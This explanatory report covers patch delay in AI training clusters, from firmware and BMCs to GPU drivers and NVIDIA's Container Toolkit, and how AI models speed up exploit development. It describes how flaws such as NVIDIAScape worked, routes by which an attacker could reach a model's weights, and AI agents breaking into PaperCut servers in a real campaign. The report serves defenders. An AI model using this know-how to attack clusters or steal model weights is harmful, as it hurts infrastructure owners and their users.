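# Patch delay in AI training infrastructure when AI speeds up exploit development

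## What an AI cluster runs that its owner cannot patch

AI developers train and serve large models on clusters, which are buildings full of servers connected by fast networks. Each server holds several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The developer writes the training program, but most of the code it runs on comes from other companies, and all of that code has flaws. When somebody finds a security flaw, the company responsible for the code writes a correction, called a patch, and the cluster's operator installs it on each affected machine. Patch delay is the time it takes to write and install the patch.

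Attackers use the same time to build exploits, which are programs or procedures that gain unauthorized access through a flaw. A skilled person can build one from a description of the flaw or from the patch itself, and AI models speed up this work. The defender's steps are harder to speed up because they include waiting for another company's release and stopping machines in the middle of expensive work. How much an owner can do about the wait varies by layer of the cluster.

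### One server, and then the cluster

The lowest layers are firmware, meaning software stored in a device that runs the device itself. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer inside the server, with its own processor and firmware, that can control the server even when the server is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that administrators use the BMC to monitor hardware, change start-up settings and install other firmware. They reach it over the management (or out-of-band) network, a separate network for BMCs and other control ports. When the server is turned on, UEFI firmware prepares the processors and memory and loads the operating system. AMI supplies both BMC and boot firmware to server makers, which build servers from other companies' chips and firmware and release the updates.

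A single machine can contain many of these parts. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists twenty components for the DGX B300, a GPU server that NVIDIA sells under its own name. They include power supplies from Delta and LiteON, a Broadcom switch chip, an Intel network chip and a Micron drive. The slowest update, for a programmable logic chip on the motherboard, takes over 40 minutes. NVIDIA estimates that updating everything on the motherboard side takes about two hours in sequence or 80 minutes in parallel, and that the GPU side takes under 12 minutes.

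After new firmware is copied into place, it still has to be activated. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, new BMC firmware requires a restart of the BMC, while new UEFI or GPU firmware requires a power cycle of the whole server. For the logic chips and the chips that check firmware signatures, someone has to cut the mains supply, either by pulling the plugs or through a remotely controlled power unit.

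The GPUs also contain small processors with their own firmware. The operating system and its programs use a GPU through a driver, which loads part of this firmware onto the GPU at start-up, so a driver update can include new GPU firmware. Container software runs above the driver. A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit lets programs inside containers use the GPUs.

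Network cards also run signed firmware, and some, called data processing units (DPUs), contain a complete second computer. According to NVIDIA's manual *mlxfwreset*, loading new card firmware can require anything from a driver restart to a reboot, depending on how much the new version differs from the old. For the cards in the GB300, a recent NVIDIA rack, Lenovo tells customers to cut and restore the power. NVIDIA also requires a power cycle for NVLink switches, which connect GPUs and have their own BMC and start-up firmware. Ed Tanous of NVIDIA counted about 60 running implementations of OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, in a single GB200 rack, according to AMI's *Inside the Inaugural OpenBMC Meetup* (2026).

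The cluster also runs a scheduler, commonly Slurm or Kubernetes, which assigns jobs to machines. In a cloud, there may also be a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual machines and isolates them from each other.

The table gives the usual position for a cluster of NVIDIA GPU servers. Individual products depart from it.

| Layer | Who writes the code | Who signs it | Who can install an update | What must stop |
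|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI | Firmware supplier and server maker, with code from the processor vendor | Server maker | Owner, or the cloud provider on rented machines | The whole server |
| BMC | Firmware supplier or server maker, often from OpenBMC | Server maker | Whoever holds the BMC's credentials | The BMC; the server can usually keep working |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Owner or provider; the driver's administrator for the part that comes with the driver | The whole server, or all work on its GPUs |
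| GPU driver | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, the Linux distributor, or an owner that builds it | Administrator of the operating system | All work on the machine's GPUs |
| Container software | NVIDIA and open-source projects | The publisher of the package, or an owner that builds it | Administrator of the operating system | The launch of new containers, briefly |
| Network card | Card vendor | Card vendor, sometimes also the customer | Administrator of the server; the provider where it keeps the DPU | The card's traffic, and often the server |
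| Switch | Switch vendor | Switch vendor | Network operator | Traffic through the switch |
| Scheduler | Open-source projects | The publisher of the package, or an owner that builds it | Cluster operator | New job launches; running jobs usually continue |
| Hypervisor | Cloud provider or an open-source project | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Nothing, if the provider can update live; otherwise the virtual machines must move or restart |

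### Why an owner cannot repair signed firmware

Makers sign firmware to keep altered versions off their devices. The maker computes a short digest of the firmware file and signs the digest with a private key. The device holds the matching public key, or a digest of that key, and checks the signature before it installs or runs the file. Changing a single byte changes the digest, so the check fails whether the change is an intruder's or a repair by the machine's owner.

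*Intel® Boot Guard* describes how servers with Intel processors verify UEFI code at startup. The processor first verifies a small module signed by Intel. That module reads a digest of the server maker's key from the chipset, where the maker wrote it permanently during manufacture. The key verifies two signed lists, which contain the digest of the first block of UEFI code, and that block then checks the rest. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer finds a missing length check in the UEFI code of ten thousand servers and knows which line to add. Without the server maker's private key, the engineer cannot produce a corrected version that servers enforcing Boot Guard will start from.

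Owners can patch even less of a GPU's firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how, in the Hopper and Blackwell generations, a security processor starts from code fixed in the chip and verifies the next piece of firmware, which then verifies and loads the main GPU firmware.

Devices also remain vulnerable to key leaks from years ago because nobody can change the digest in the hardware, according to conference slides from the UEFI Forum (2025). These devices still accept anything signed with a leaked key.

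Missing source code is a separate obstacle, which NVIDIA has faced as a customer. Its security researchers reverse-engineered a widely used BMC firmware package without the source, found 18 flaws and built nine working exploits. Although they understood the flaws, the fixes still had to come from AMI, the firmware's vendor. NVIDIA sent AMI detailed reports, and AMI then coordinated fixes across its customers.

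Some hardware lets owners install their own keys, but this gives them only limited control over firmware. Hillier and Zhang, two NVIDIA engineers, drafted a scheme for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs. Under this scheme, the owner adds its signature on top of the vendor's wherever the vendor signs, so the owner can block a firmware version but cannot write one. NVIDIA has a comparable arrangement for network cards. Its *Secure Firmware Update* describes how customers can re-sign an image with their own keys and list forbidden versions. This helps keep old, flawed versions off the card but does not give customers the source code for a new one.

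Very large buyers can get more control over their firmware. 9elements' *Hardware assisted root of trust mechanism and coreboot internals* describes machines that carry the owner's key in their fuses, with the server makers' keys subordinate to it. Permanent keys make resale harder because they tie the hardware to one owner, a problem described in CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*. On paper, the Open Compute Project's requirements go further by giving owners the right to update firmware and to choose and change the signing key. But owners can repair the firmware themselves only if they also have code they can build.

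### The layers an owner can rebuild

Owners often do have the source code for software higher in the stack. Linux, Slurm, Kubernetes and much container software are open source, so a capable operator can fix a flaw and install the corrected build without waiting for a release. NVIDIA also publishes the source of its GPU driver's kernel modules, which run inside the operating system with full privileges. For Blackwell and later GPUs, NVIDIA supports only these open modules. Even so, the modules must match the version of the rest of the driver, and the GPU still verifies its own firmware.

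The BMC can belong to this group too, if the owner arranged it early enough. According to AMI, Meta installs OpenBMC directly from the project's main line of development every week. Few others can do this. More than 15 variants of OpenBMC are in use, most of them controlled by chip vendors or hardware partners with their own release schedules, and Meta's pace is not feasible for those vendors. An AI developer that buys a finished server with a vendor's variant gets updates on the vendor's schedule, even though much of the source code is public.

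### From a layer to the model

An attacker would most want to copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because whoever has them has the model. The weights sit in GPU memory while the model trains or answers users, and they pass through the server's main memory (host memory) when the operator loads or saves them. Firmware typically has full access to a system's memory and processors, as IBM notes, so control of UEFI gives access to host memory. An attacker who controls a BMC may be able to take over the server, as NVIDIA's researchers showed when they went from a BMC to a command line on the host without any user's password. The GPU's internal controllers can transfer data to and from both host and GPU memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, and the driver manages GPU memory. *NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz,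 describes a flaw that gave a malicious container full control of the host and access to the models of other customers on the same hardware. Network cards read and write memory directly to move data fast, and switches carry whatever the GPUs exchange, which may include weights. A scheduler can start an attacker's job on a machine with access to the stored model. A hypervisor can read the memory of the virtual machines above it unless the hardware encrypts that memory. Not every flaw in these layers exposes the weights, since many only crash a device or require access that the attacker lacks.

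### Owners and tenants

AI developers often don't own the clusters they use, though "the owner" has so far meant the developer. OpenAI rents its computing capacity, as of 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic has arranged financing to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, as well as five data centres from Fluidstack. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use hardware that Epoch AI counts as owned by their parent companies.

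A developer that owns its servers deals with the server maker directly and decides when to stop a machine. A tenant that rents bare machines, meaning whole servers without the provider's hypervisor, has less control. The cloud company Lambda gives such tenants direct access to processors, memory, GPUs and disks, but it operates the BMC and the DPU itself. On Amazon's bare machines, a dedicated chip prevents the server's main processors from updating firmware, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. This restriction protects later tenants, because a tenant that could rewrite firmware could leave malicious code behind for the next one. Oracle reinstalls firmware for each new tenancy. Tenants are still responsible for the software that runs above the firmware. Google Cloud's *Bare Metal Solution overview*, for example, makes customers responsible for patching the operating system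 and any hypervisor they run.

A tenant that rents virtual machines also cannot patch the hypervisor. This can be an advantage, because a provider may patch it better than most owners could. AWS, for example, replaces its hypervisor while it is running, with almost no noticeable effect on customers' work. The tenant still has to update its own operating system and containers, and usually its GPU driver. For everything below those, the provider decides when to patch, and the tenant has to trust the provider's word that it has done so.

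### The stages of a fix

A fix begins with a report of the flaw. If attackers exploit the flaw before a fix is available, it is a zero-day. In the better case, a researcher tells the vendor privately, and both observe an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until fixes are ready. Wiz reported the container flaw this way on May 17, 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15, so the vendor's stage lasted 59 days. Wiz published its own account two days after the bulletin.

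When the flaw is published, it receives a public identifier called a CVE number (here CVE-2025-23266) and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10 (here 9.0). A high score does not mean that anyone is exploiting the flaw. To check for that, defenders use the KEV catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited. A flaw that is not on the list may still be exploited, because CISA can add it only after an attack comes to light.

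The flaw is now an N-day, meaning it is publicly known and has a fix but is still open on machines that haven't been updated. Attackers can learn what the flaw was by comparing the code before and after the fix. This is called patch diffing, and it works on closed firmware as well as open source. Time-to-exploit is the time from disclosure to a working exploit or, in some datasets, to the first observed attack. The two measures can differ by weeks for the same flaw, because an exploit can exist that long before anyone observes its use.

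After the chip vendor or firmware supplier delivers corrected code, each server maker has to build it into the firmware for each of its models, test it and sign it, a stage that container software mostly skips. Until the server maker finishes, a public description of the flaw may be available while the owner has no update for its servers.

Next the operator tests the release on a few machines, because a bad update, like an attack, can halt a training run. To roll it out, the operator drains each machine, moving work off it before updating it. A training run that spans thousands of GPUs may have to stop and restart from a checkpoint, a saved state of the run. Until the flaw is patched, the operator can apply a compensating control, a measure that makes the flaw harder to reach or use. For the container flaw, NVIDIA offered a setting that switched off the vulnerable feature.

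The last machine in a cluster may get a fix long after the first because it was in repair during the rollout or running a job that nobody wanted to interrupt. Patch latency, the time from a flaw's disclosure to the installation of its fix on a given machine, therefore differs between machines. So does the exposure window, the time during which a working exploit exists and the machine is still unpatched. The fleet's average latency can be low even when a few forgotten servers stay vulnerable for months. Hardware past its end of support, the date after which the vendor stops issuing security fixes, may never get a fix.

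## How fast a disclosed flaw becomes a working exploit

An attacker can use a patch to find the flaw it repairs. The vendor's advisory usually names the affected versions, the class of flaw and what an attacker could gain from it. Attackers can learn more by patch diffing, which means comparing the old and new versions of the software. For example, if only the new version rejects messages longer than 256 bytes, the old one probably mishandles them.

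Most of the work comes after that. A large release can contain thousands of unrelated changes, so the attacker has to find the one that matters, then work out which input reaches that code and what goes wrong when it does. The attacker then sets up the vulnerable version on a separate machine and feeds it input until it fails, usually with a crash at first. Going from a crash to control of the machine can take many more attempts, because modern operating systems move code and data to unpredictable addresses and block the simplest techniques.

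AI agents, meaning language models that can run programs and act on the results, shorten each of these stages. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple setup that the AI company Anthropic uses to look for new flaws. A container with no internet connection holds the program and its source code. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check the guess, and repeats this until it has a working demonstration or gives up. Many copies run at once, each starting from a different file. A human expert could do the same work, but slowly, and much of it is tedious. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect that defences that mainly make exploitation tedious may become considerably weaker.

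The code can also reveal more than the accompanying description. In November 2024 an automated testing tool reported a Linux flaw that let a program read memory outside its permitted area. The same miscalculation also let the program write there, which is much more dangerous, and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview used the write to build its exploit. An operator who relied on the original report would have ranked the flaw too low.

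### Why the published figures disagree

The best-known time-to-exploit figures come from the annual M-Trends report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) gives the latest one, a mean of minus seven days. Google's Cloud Threat Horizons report puts the time from disclosure to breach at under 72 hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) includes a flaw that attackers used within four days of disclosure, and Carlini and colleagues report exploits that a model developed in less than a day. These figures measure different intervals, so they can all be correct.

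| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, given by Czarniak | Release of the patch | First exploitation | Flaws that attackers exploited | Mean of −7 days |
| Google, Cloud Threat Horizons | Disclosure | Breach | Attacks on cloud users | Under 72 hours |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Disclosure | First observed attack | One flaw in remote-access software | Within 4 days |
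| Carlini and colleagues | Start of the model's work | Working exploit | Two Linux flaws, picked from a larger test | Half a day; under a day |

A negative time-to-exploit means the attack came before the patch, so the flaw was a zero-day. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025. In one case, criminals were exploiting Oracle's E-Business Suite by August 9, weeks before Oracle had a patch. In *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Markovic (2026) reports that the same Google group recorded 127 exploited flaws that year, so about seven in ten were zero-days.

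With that share of zero-days, a mean of minus seven days is compatible with very different speeds for N-days. For example, seven of ten exploited flaws might be zero-days. If attacks on the zero-days began ten days before the patch and attacks on the three N-days began within hours of it, the mean is (7 × −10 + 3 × 0) / 10 = −7 days. If attacks on the zero-days instead began 19 days before the patch and attacks on the N-days 21 days after it, the mean is (7 × −19 + 3 × 21) / 10 = −7 days. An operator who patches in a week is too slow for the N-days in the first case but has two weeks to spare in the second. Mandiant's mean is therefore close to useless for planning a rollout, although it does show how often attackers get in before any patch exists.

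The choice of average matters too. In this example, the median would be −10 days in the first case and −19 in the second. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) lists Mandiant's figures by year and calls them medians, but Mandiant calls the latest one a mean. The figures fall from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 in 2020, 32 in 2021–22, 5 in 2023, −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025.

Most of the fall in this series had happened by 2023, which is evidence against AI as the main cause. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was still testing in early 2026, had a success rate near 0% at developing exploits by itself. AI may have helped human attackers before then, but agents working alone can hardly explain the figure for 2025. According to Charrier and colleagues, espionage groups linked to China seem to have become quicker at developing exploits and sharing them with one another,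 which may explain part of the fall. The most recent years may also look faster than they were. If analysts group flaws by year of disclosure, the 2025 average does not yet include 2025 flaws that attackers first use in 2027.

Counts of exploited flaws show more clearly what changed in 2026. According to Markovic, Google's group recorded 141 between January and August, already more than in all of 2025. The monthly average of zero-days rose from 8 to 11. Subtracting these from the totals shows that N-days rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6, so they make up roughly four of the seven additional flaws a month. The group's researchers think attackers may be using language models to analyse patches and build exploits for N-days. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, because monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

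The mix of exploited flaws also changed. The group rated 28 of the flaws exploited in 2025 as high-risk, and 75 of those exploited between January and August 2026. It gives this rating to flaws that offer attackers a direct and notable effect without major obstacles, and that they can usually exploit reliably and on a wide scale (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

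These statistics cover only flaws with an observed attack, which made up 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. Most flaws are never exploited, but the exposure window opens once a working exploit exists. A group that wants to copy a model's weights has good reason to use its exploit quietly and on few targets, so its attacks may not appear in these statistics. For that kind of attacker, the time to a working exploit is the safer measure, and the best evidence for it comes from experiments.

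### Timed tests with AI models

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory-corruption flaws reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable. For each, it tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user administrator privileges, using additional flaws where necessary. More than half of the 40 attempts succeeded, so the model exploited at least 21 of the original 100 flaws, with no human help after the initial request.

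The researchers describe two of the successes in detail. One took half a day and cost under $1,000. The other combined two separate flaws, neither enough alone, and took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The model started from a CVE number and the identifier of the code change that fixed the flaw, both public. Carlini and colleagues say this work has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw.

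Both exploits work only if the attacker is already running a program on the machine and has a network-administration right that most hardened machines don't grant. The first requirement protects a shared cluster less than an office server, because clusters routinely run users' jobs and customers' containers.

A more serious doubt is whether the model was recalling existing exploits. The patches were over a year old, and in a few other cases the model referred to published instructions for exploiting the same flaw. Anthropic responds that the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws. It found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, another operating system, and after several hours of scanning produced an exploit that gives an attacker without an account complete control. This shows that the model can do more than recall, although the flaw was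 unusually easy to exploit because several standard defences did not apply. On Linux, several thousand scans found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but produced no successful remote exploit.

The prices also cover only successes that the researchers chose to write up, and an attacker has to pay for the failures too. In a separate search of the operating system OpenBSD, the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but all thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. A well-funded group could easily afford either sum.

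Success rates are lower on ExploitGym, an independent benchmark that Willison describes in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Researchers from Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute and two other American universities built it from 898 real flaws in popular software, including the Linux kernel. In each task, the model receives a report of a flaw and has to produce a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 on 54 (6%).

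These models therefore failed to exploit most of the flaws. But attackers need only one flaw they can exploit, and a server with a long patch latency accumulates many. If a machine has ten unpatched flaws of the benchmark's average difficulty, and the chances of exploiting each are independent, the chance that Mythos Preview could exploit at least one is 1 − 0.825¹⁰, or about 85%. Real flaws are not independent, and many would be out of the attacker's reach, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly a backlog of unapplied patches becomes dangerous.

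These success rates also go out of date fast. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. The test left out some of the browser's protections for both models.

### Agents in real attacks

Attackers can move quickly without AI. The four-day case in Google's study concerns BeyondTrust, whose products let support staff control computers remotely. An AI research agent called Hacktron found the flaw, which let anyone run commands on the system without logging in. Google's group saw one set of attackers use it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven, so an owner who took a week to patch would have been exposed to all six. Markovic does not attribute their exploits to AI.

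The clearest case of attackers using AI is a campaign against PaperCut, a print management program. PaperCut released emergency patches on August 27, 2026, for two flaws that attackers were already using, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Together the flaws let an intruder skip the login, change the server's settings and run code on it. Four days after the patches came out, someone began attacking PaperCut servers around the world with hundreds of AI agents.

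GreyNoise, a security company that runs internet sensors to attract and record attacks, described the campaign in *Agents Gone Wild* (2026). The company had been tracking one of the addresses involved since early July because of attacks on other companies' firewalls and on Proxmox VE, which manages virtual machines. The operator, probably a Russian speaker, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the campaign did not depend on a restricted model like Mythos Preview.

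The agents broke into at least 440 servers in 48 countries, some in under 30 seconds (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*). In at least 12 cases, the intruders then gained administrator rights over the organization's network. Nearly half of the servers, 204, belonged to educational institutions (Ticong, 2026, *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*).

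These seconds cover a break-in with a finished exploit. Developing the exploit took longer, and some records of that work survive because the operator left them exposed on the internet. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files that record an AI-assisted project from initial research to a demonstration exploit and then repeated waves of attacks. When attempts failed, the agents noted what was blocking them and what to try next, and changes to the code and another wave of attacks followed. This kind of trial and error takes human attackers a long time.

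A patch can still prevent damage when a flaw's time-to-exploit is negative, meaning that attacks began before the patch was released. PaperCut's time-to-exploit was negative by Mandiant's definition, but an organization that installed the patch within three days still avoided the agents' campaign, which caused most of the known damage.

In November 2026 Google reported an AI framework that analyses security patches and generates exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponizes Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Reports* gives its name as exploit_agent and describes it as a threat to web applications. The framework exploited patched flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*), and attackers reportedly used it in real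 intrusions (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). This is stronger evidence of AI's role than the rise in exploited N-days, which could have had other causes. Web applications are also the easiest target for such a tool, because an attacker can often install the same software and practise on it.

### Exploits that don't wait for the patch

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the programming language OCaml, argued in August 2026 that attackers can now start before a patch is released. Open-source developers often share a proposed fix for public discussion. Madhavapeddy considers a few days of discussion normal and a release within a week or two reasonable. Willison (2026) reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that about ten minutes after one fix became public, a website was receiving requests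 that tested for that kind of flaw. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories.

The requests show only that somebody was trying, so the ten minutes is better understood as the time before an attacker starts work than as a time-to-exploit in either sense. If a program that watched for new fixes passed each one to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, a working exploit for an open-source flaw could follow in roughly ten minutes plus half a day.

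Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, also quotes Madhavapeddy's claim that his own agents found the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", even without the patch. If a rough hint is enough, an embargo fails as soon as anyone reveals which part of a program is flawed. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one flaw in open-source code and the person giving the hint already knew the answer. Still, the costs of Anthropic's OpenBSD search make the claim plausible. Its runs cost at most $20 each on average, and most of the total expense came from not knowing where to look. A hint that narrowed the search to twenty files would cut the cost of one pass over them to about $400.

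Some serious flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, show how long an embargo may have to hold. According to a timeline that Willison quotes, the security company Wiz found the first flaw on August 19, 2026, with the help of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, and by the next day had confirmed that an attacker without an account could run code on Drupal, a widely used system for building websites. Details leaked in October. Calif, another company that had reported the flaws, then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The video revealed little more and was soon taken down, but copies spread and sped up other people's work. More demonstration exploits were circulating on October 21.

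The people who found the PHP flaw took a day to show that it was exploitable, then had to keep it secret for about two months. An embargo on server firmware can involve the chip vendor, the firmware supplier and every affected server maker, so rumours can start in more places.

### How much of this applies to firmware

Nearly all of this evidence concerns open-source software or programs exposed to the internet, so it applies most directly to the upper layers of an AI cluster. These include Linux and the software that serves models to users, such as vLLM and Ollama. Markovic reports that Google's group counted 212 flaws disclosed in such serving software in 2026. Nearly a quarter came from interfaces that don't require a login or from servers that attackers can use to send requests on their behalf.

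Firmware usually gives an attacker less to work with because only the compiled file is public. Patch diffing then means comparing machine instructions, and if the maker encrypts the file, the attacker must first extract the code from a device. AI models reduce this obstacle. Mythos Preview, for example, has reconstructed source code from closed programs and found firmware flaws that give full control of smartphones. Some firmware source code is also public. Many makers build their UEFI firmware from the open-source project EDK II, so attackers may be able to read a fix there before a server maker releases it.

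Testing is a bigger problem. A web application in a container starts in seconds, and a model can crash it a thousand times overnight. Testing an exploit for UEFI or GPU firmware may require the real server, and each failed attempt can force a power cycle or leave the machine unable to start until someone restores its firmware. BMC firmware is easier to test because much of it is a small Linux system that can run in an emulator. A state-backed group could also buy the hardware. None of the experiments described here timed a model on server firmware, so we can't use the half-day figure for Linux to estimate how long an exploit for UEFI or GPU firmware would take.

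An exploit may also depend on the exact build of the software it targets. Carlini and colleagues warn that recompiling the Linux kernel with different settings would probably break their published exploits. Server makers build separate firmware for each model, so an exploit for one maker's machines may need more work before it runs on another's. This variation protects a large AI developer less than the industry as a whole, because a training cluster may contain thousands of identical servers on the same firmware version. An attacker who adapts an exploit to one of those servers doesn't need to adapt it again for the others.

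How fast a flaw becomes an exploit depends largely on the class of flaw. Memory-corruption exploits rely on the layout of memory, which can change from build to build. An attack that uses a missing login check, or a field whose contents are run as a command (command injection), usually works the same way in every build. Charrier and colleagues note that command-injection flaws often allow reliable attacks without the complexity of memory corruption, and that they were common in the web interfaces of business appliances. The BeyondTrust flaw was a command injection, and the PaperCut attack began by bypassing a login. A BMC is firmware, but it also has a web interface and a login, so an operator should expect a flaw there to become exploitable about as fast as one in a web application. A memory-corruption flaw deep in UEFI code will probably take longer to exploit.

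Attackers still have to reach the device, and a campaign like the one against PaperCut, which found its victims on the internet, could not reach a BMC on a well-separated management network. Separation doesn't slow exploit development, though, so somebody may have an exploit ready by the time they gain a foothold. Defenders might not notice its first use. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in 2025 in routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of networks, and think the true number is higher because most such devices can't run intrusion-detection software. BMCs generally can't run it either, so attacks on them are especially likely to be missing from the KEV catalogue.

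## GPU drivers and container software

A program that trains or serves a model runs with few privileges, but to use a GPU it relies on code that has nearly full privileges. That code includes the GPU driver, the GPU's firmware and, for programs in containers, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. A flaw in any of these can let someone who is only allowed to run one job take control of the host server and everything on it.

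The main part of the driver runs in the operating system's kernel, the core that manages memory and enforces every program's permissions. On Linux, a program sends requests to the driver through a device file, for example to get GPU memory, and the driver carries them out with the kernel's privileges. The security company Quarkslab points out that unprivileged users can send most of these requests, although NVIDIA meant them for its own software. An attacker can therefore send requests that NVIDIA's software never would. Quarkslab found two flaws in NVIDIA's open Linux modules that an ordinary process could trigger, and used them to read and write kernel memory. With that access, an attacker can give their own program administrator rights.

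The GPU's firmware schedules work on the chip and receives some of a program's requests through the driver. Because the GPU can copy data to and from the server's main memory, an attacker who controls its firmware may be able to overwrite the operating system kernel directly. Many servers limit this with an IOMMU, a unit that restricts the memory addresses each device can reach. Some risk remains because the driver must give the GPU access to part of main memory for normal work.

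A container shares the host's kernel but normally cannot access the GPU. When a container starts, the GPU container toolkit adds the GPU's device files and the matching driver libraries to it. The toolkit needs administrator rights on the host to do this, so it runs with those rights while setting up a container that a stranger may have built.

### NVIDIAScape

The flaw Wiz named NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266) was in this start-up step. Container software can run hooks, small programs that start at fixed points in a container's lifecycle. The toolkit used a hook that ran on the host with full privileges while the container was starting.

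When a Linux program starts, it receives a list of named settings called environment variables, some of which affect what code it loads. A container image can include such a list for the programs inside the container. Under the industry standard for containers, hooks of this type also receive the image's list unless they are configured not to, and NVIDIA hadn't configured its hook that way. A malicious image could therefore make the privileged hook load the attacker's code, which then had full control of the host. Zero Day Initiative, which runs the hacking contest Pwn2Own, gives the same cause in its advisory *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). The flaw involved no memory corruption, so an exploit would need little or no adaptation from one server to the next.

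NVIDIA published its bulletin on July 15, 2025, 59 days after Wiz reported the flaw at Pwn2Own in May. Operators who read the bulletin that day had two days before Wiz published the exploit on its website. Operators who relied on the CVE database had no head start, because the record from MITRE (2025), which maintains the database, also appeared on July 17. CISA's assessment in that record, dated July 18, lists no known exploitation.

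An operator who couldn't update immediately could switch off the hook in the toolkit's configuration file. The GPU Operator, NVIDIA's tool for installing drivers and the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster, had an equivalent option. The hook helps containers built for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, run on an older driver. Switching it off could break those containers, so the stopgap was riskiest for clusters that were already behind on driver updates. Elsewhere it caused little disruption, since it required no new package and didn't interrupt running jobs.

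Administrators could also misidentify the affected machines, because sources disagree on which GPU Operator versions are vulnerable. MITRE's record lists versions up to 25.3.0, while Wiz lists versions up to 25.3.1. Checking the version of the toolkit itself is safer, because both sources list 1.17.7 as vulnerable and Wiz names 1.17.8 as the patched version.

### A fix that left the flaw open

Wiz had found a similar escape in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, a year earlier, and NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024. Wiz kept its first account vague under a long embargo to give NVIDIA and the cloud providers time to deal with the problem.

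The fix was incomplete. According to iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes, Wiz had published the details by February 13, 2025, after working with NVIDIA to close the remaining gap, CVE-2025-23359.

An operator who installed the first fix promptly would have recorded a patch latency of a few days, but the machines stayed vulnerable for about five months. The embargo offered only partial protection during that time, because NVIDIA publishes the toolkit's source code and anyone who compared the versions before and after the first fix could have noticed what it left unfixed.

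### Larger bulletins at about the same rhythm

NVIDIA publishes driver fixes in periodic bulletins. Bulletin 5861, dated September 30, 2026, listed 114 flaws, 98 in the driver and 16 in the virtual-GPU (vGPU) software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), 63 of the driver flaws were of high severity and 35 of medium severity, and some were in firmware. The driver flaws included writes outside the permitted memory, use of memory that the driver had already released, and faulty access controls.

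The worst flaw, CVE-2026-47574, scored 9.9. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that it affects the vGPU manager for Linux. The manager runs on the host, so a flaw in it can threaten every virtual machine that shares the GPU. Large training jobs usually take whole GPUs and don't need vGPU software, so the high-severity driver flaws probably matter more to a training cluster than this one.

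Driver bulletins also came out in July and October 2025 and in January and May 2026, about three or four months apart. The number of flaws fixed in each bulletin has changed much more. The May bulletin fixed 14 flaws according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* and 15 according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026). September's total was about eight times as high, while monthly disclosures across all software only doubled between January and August.

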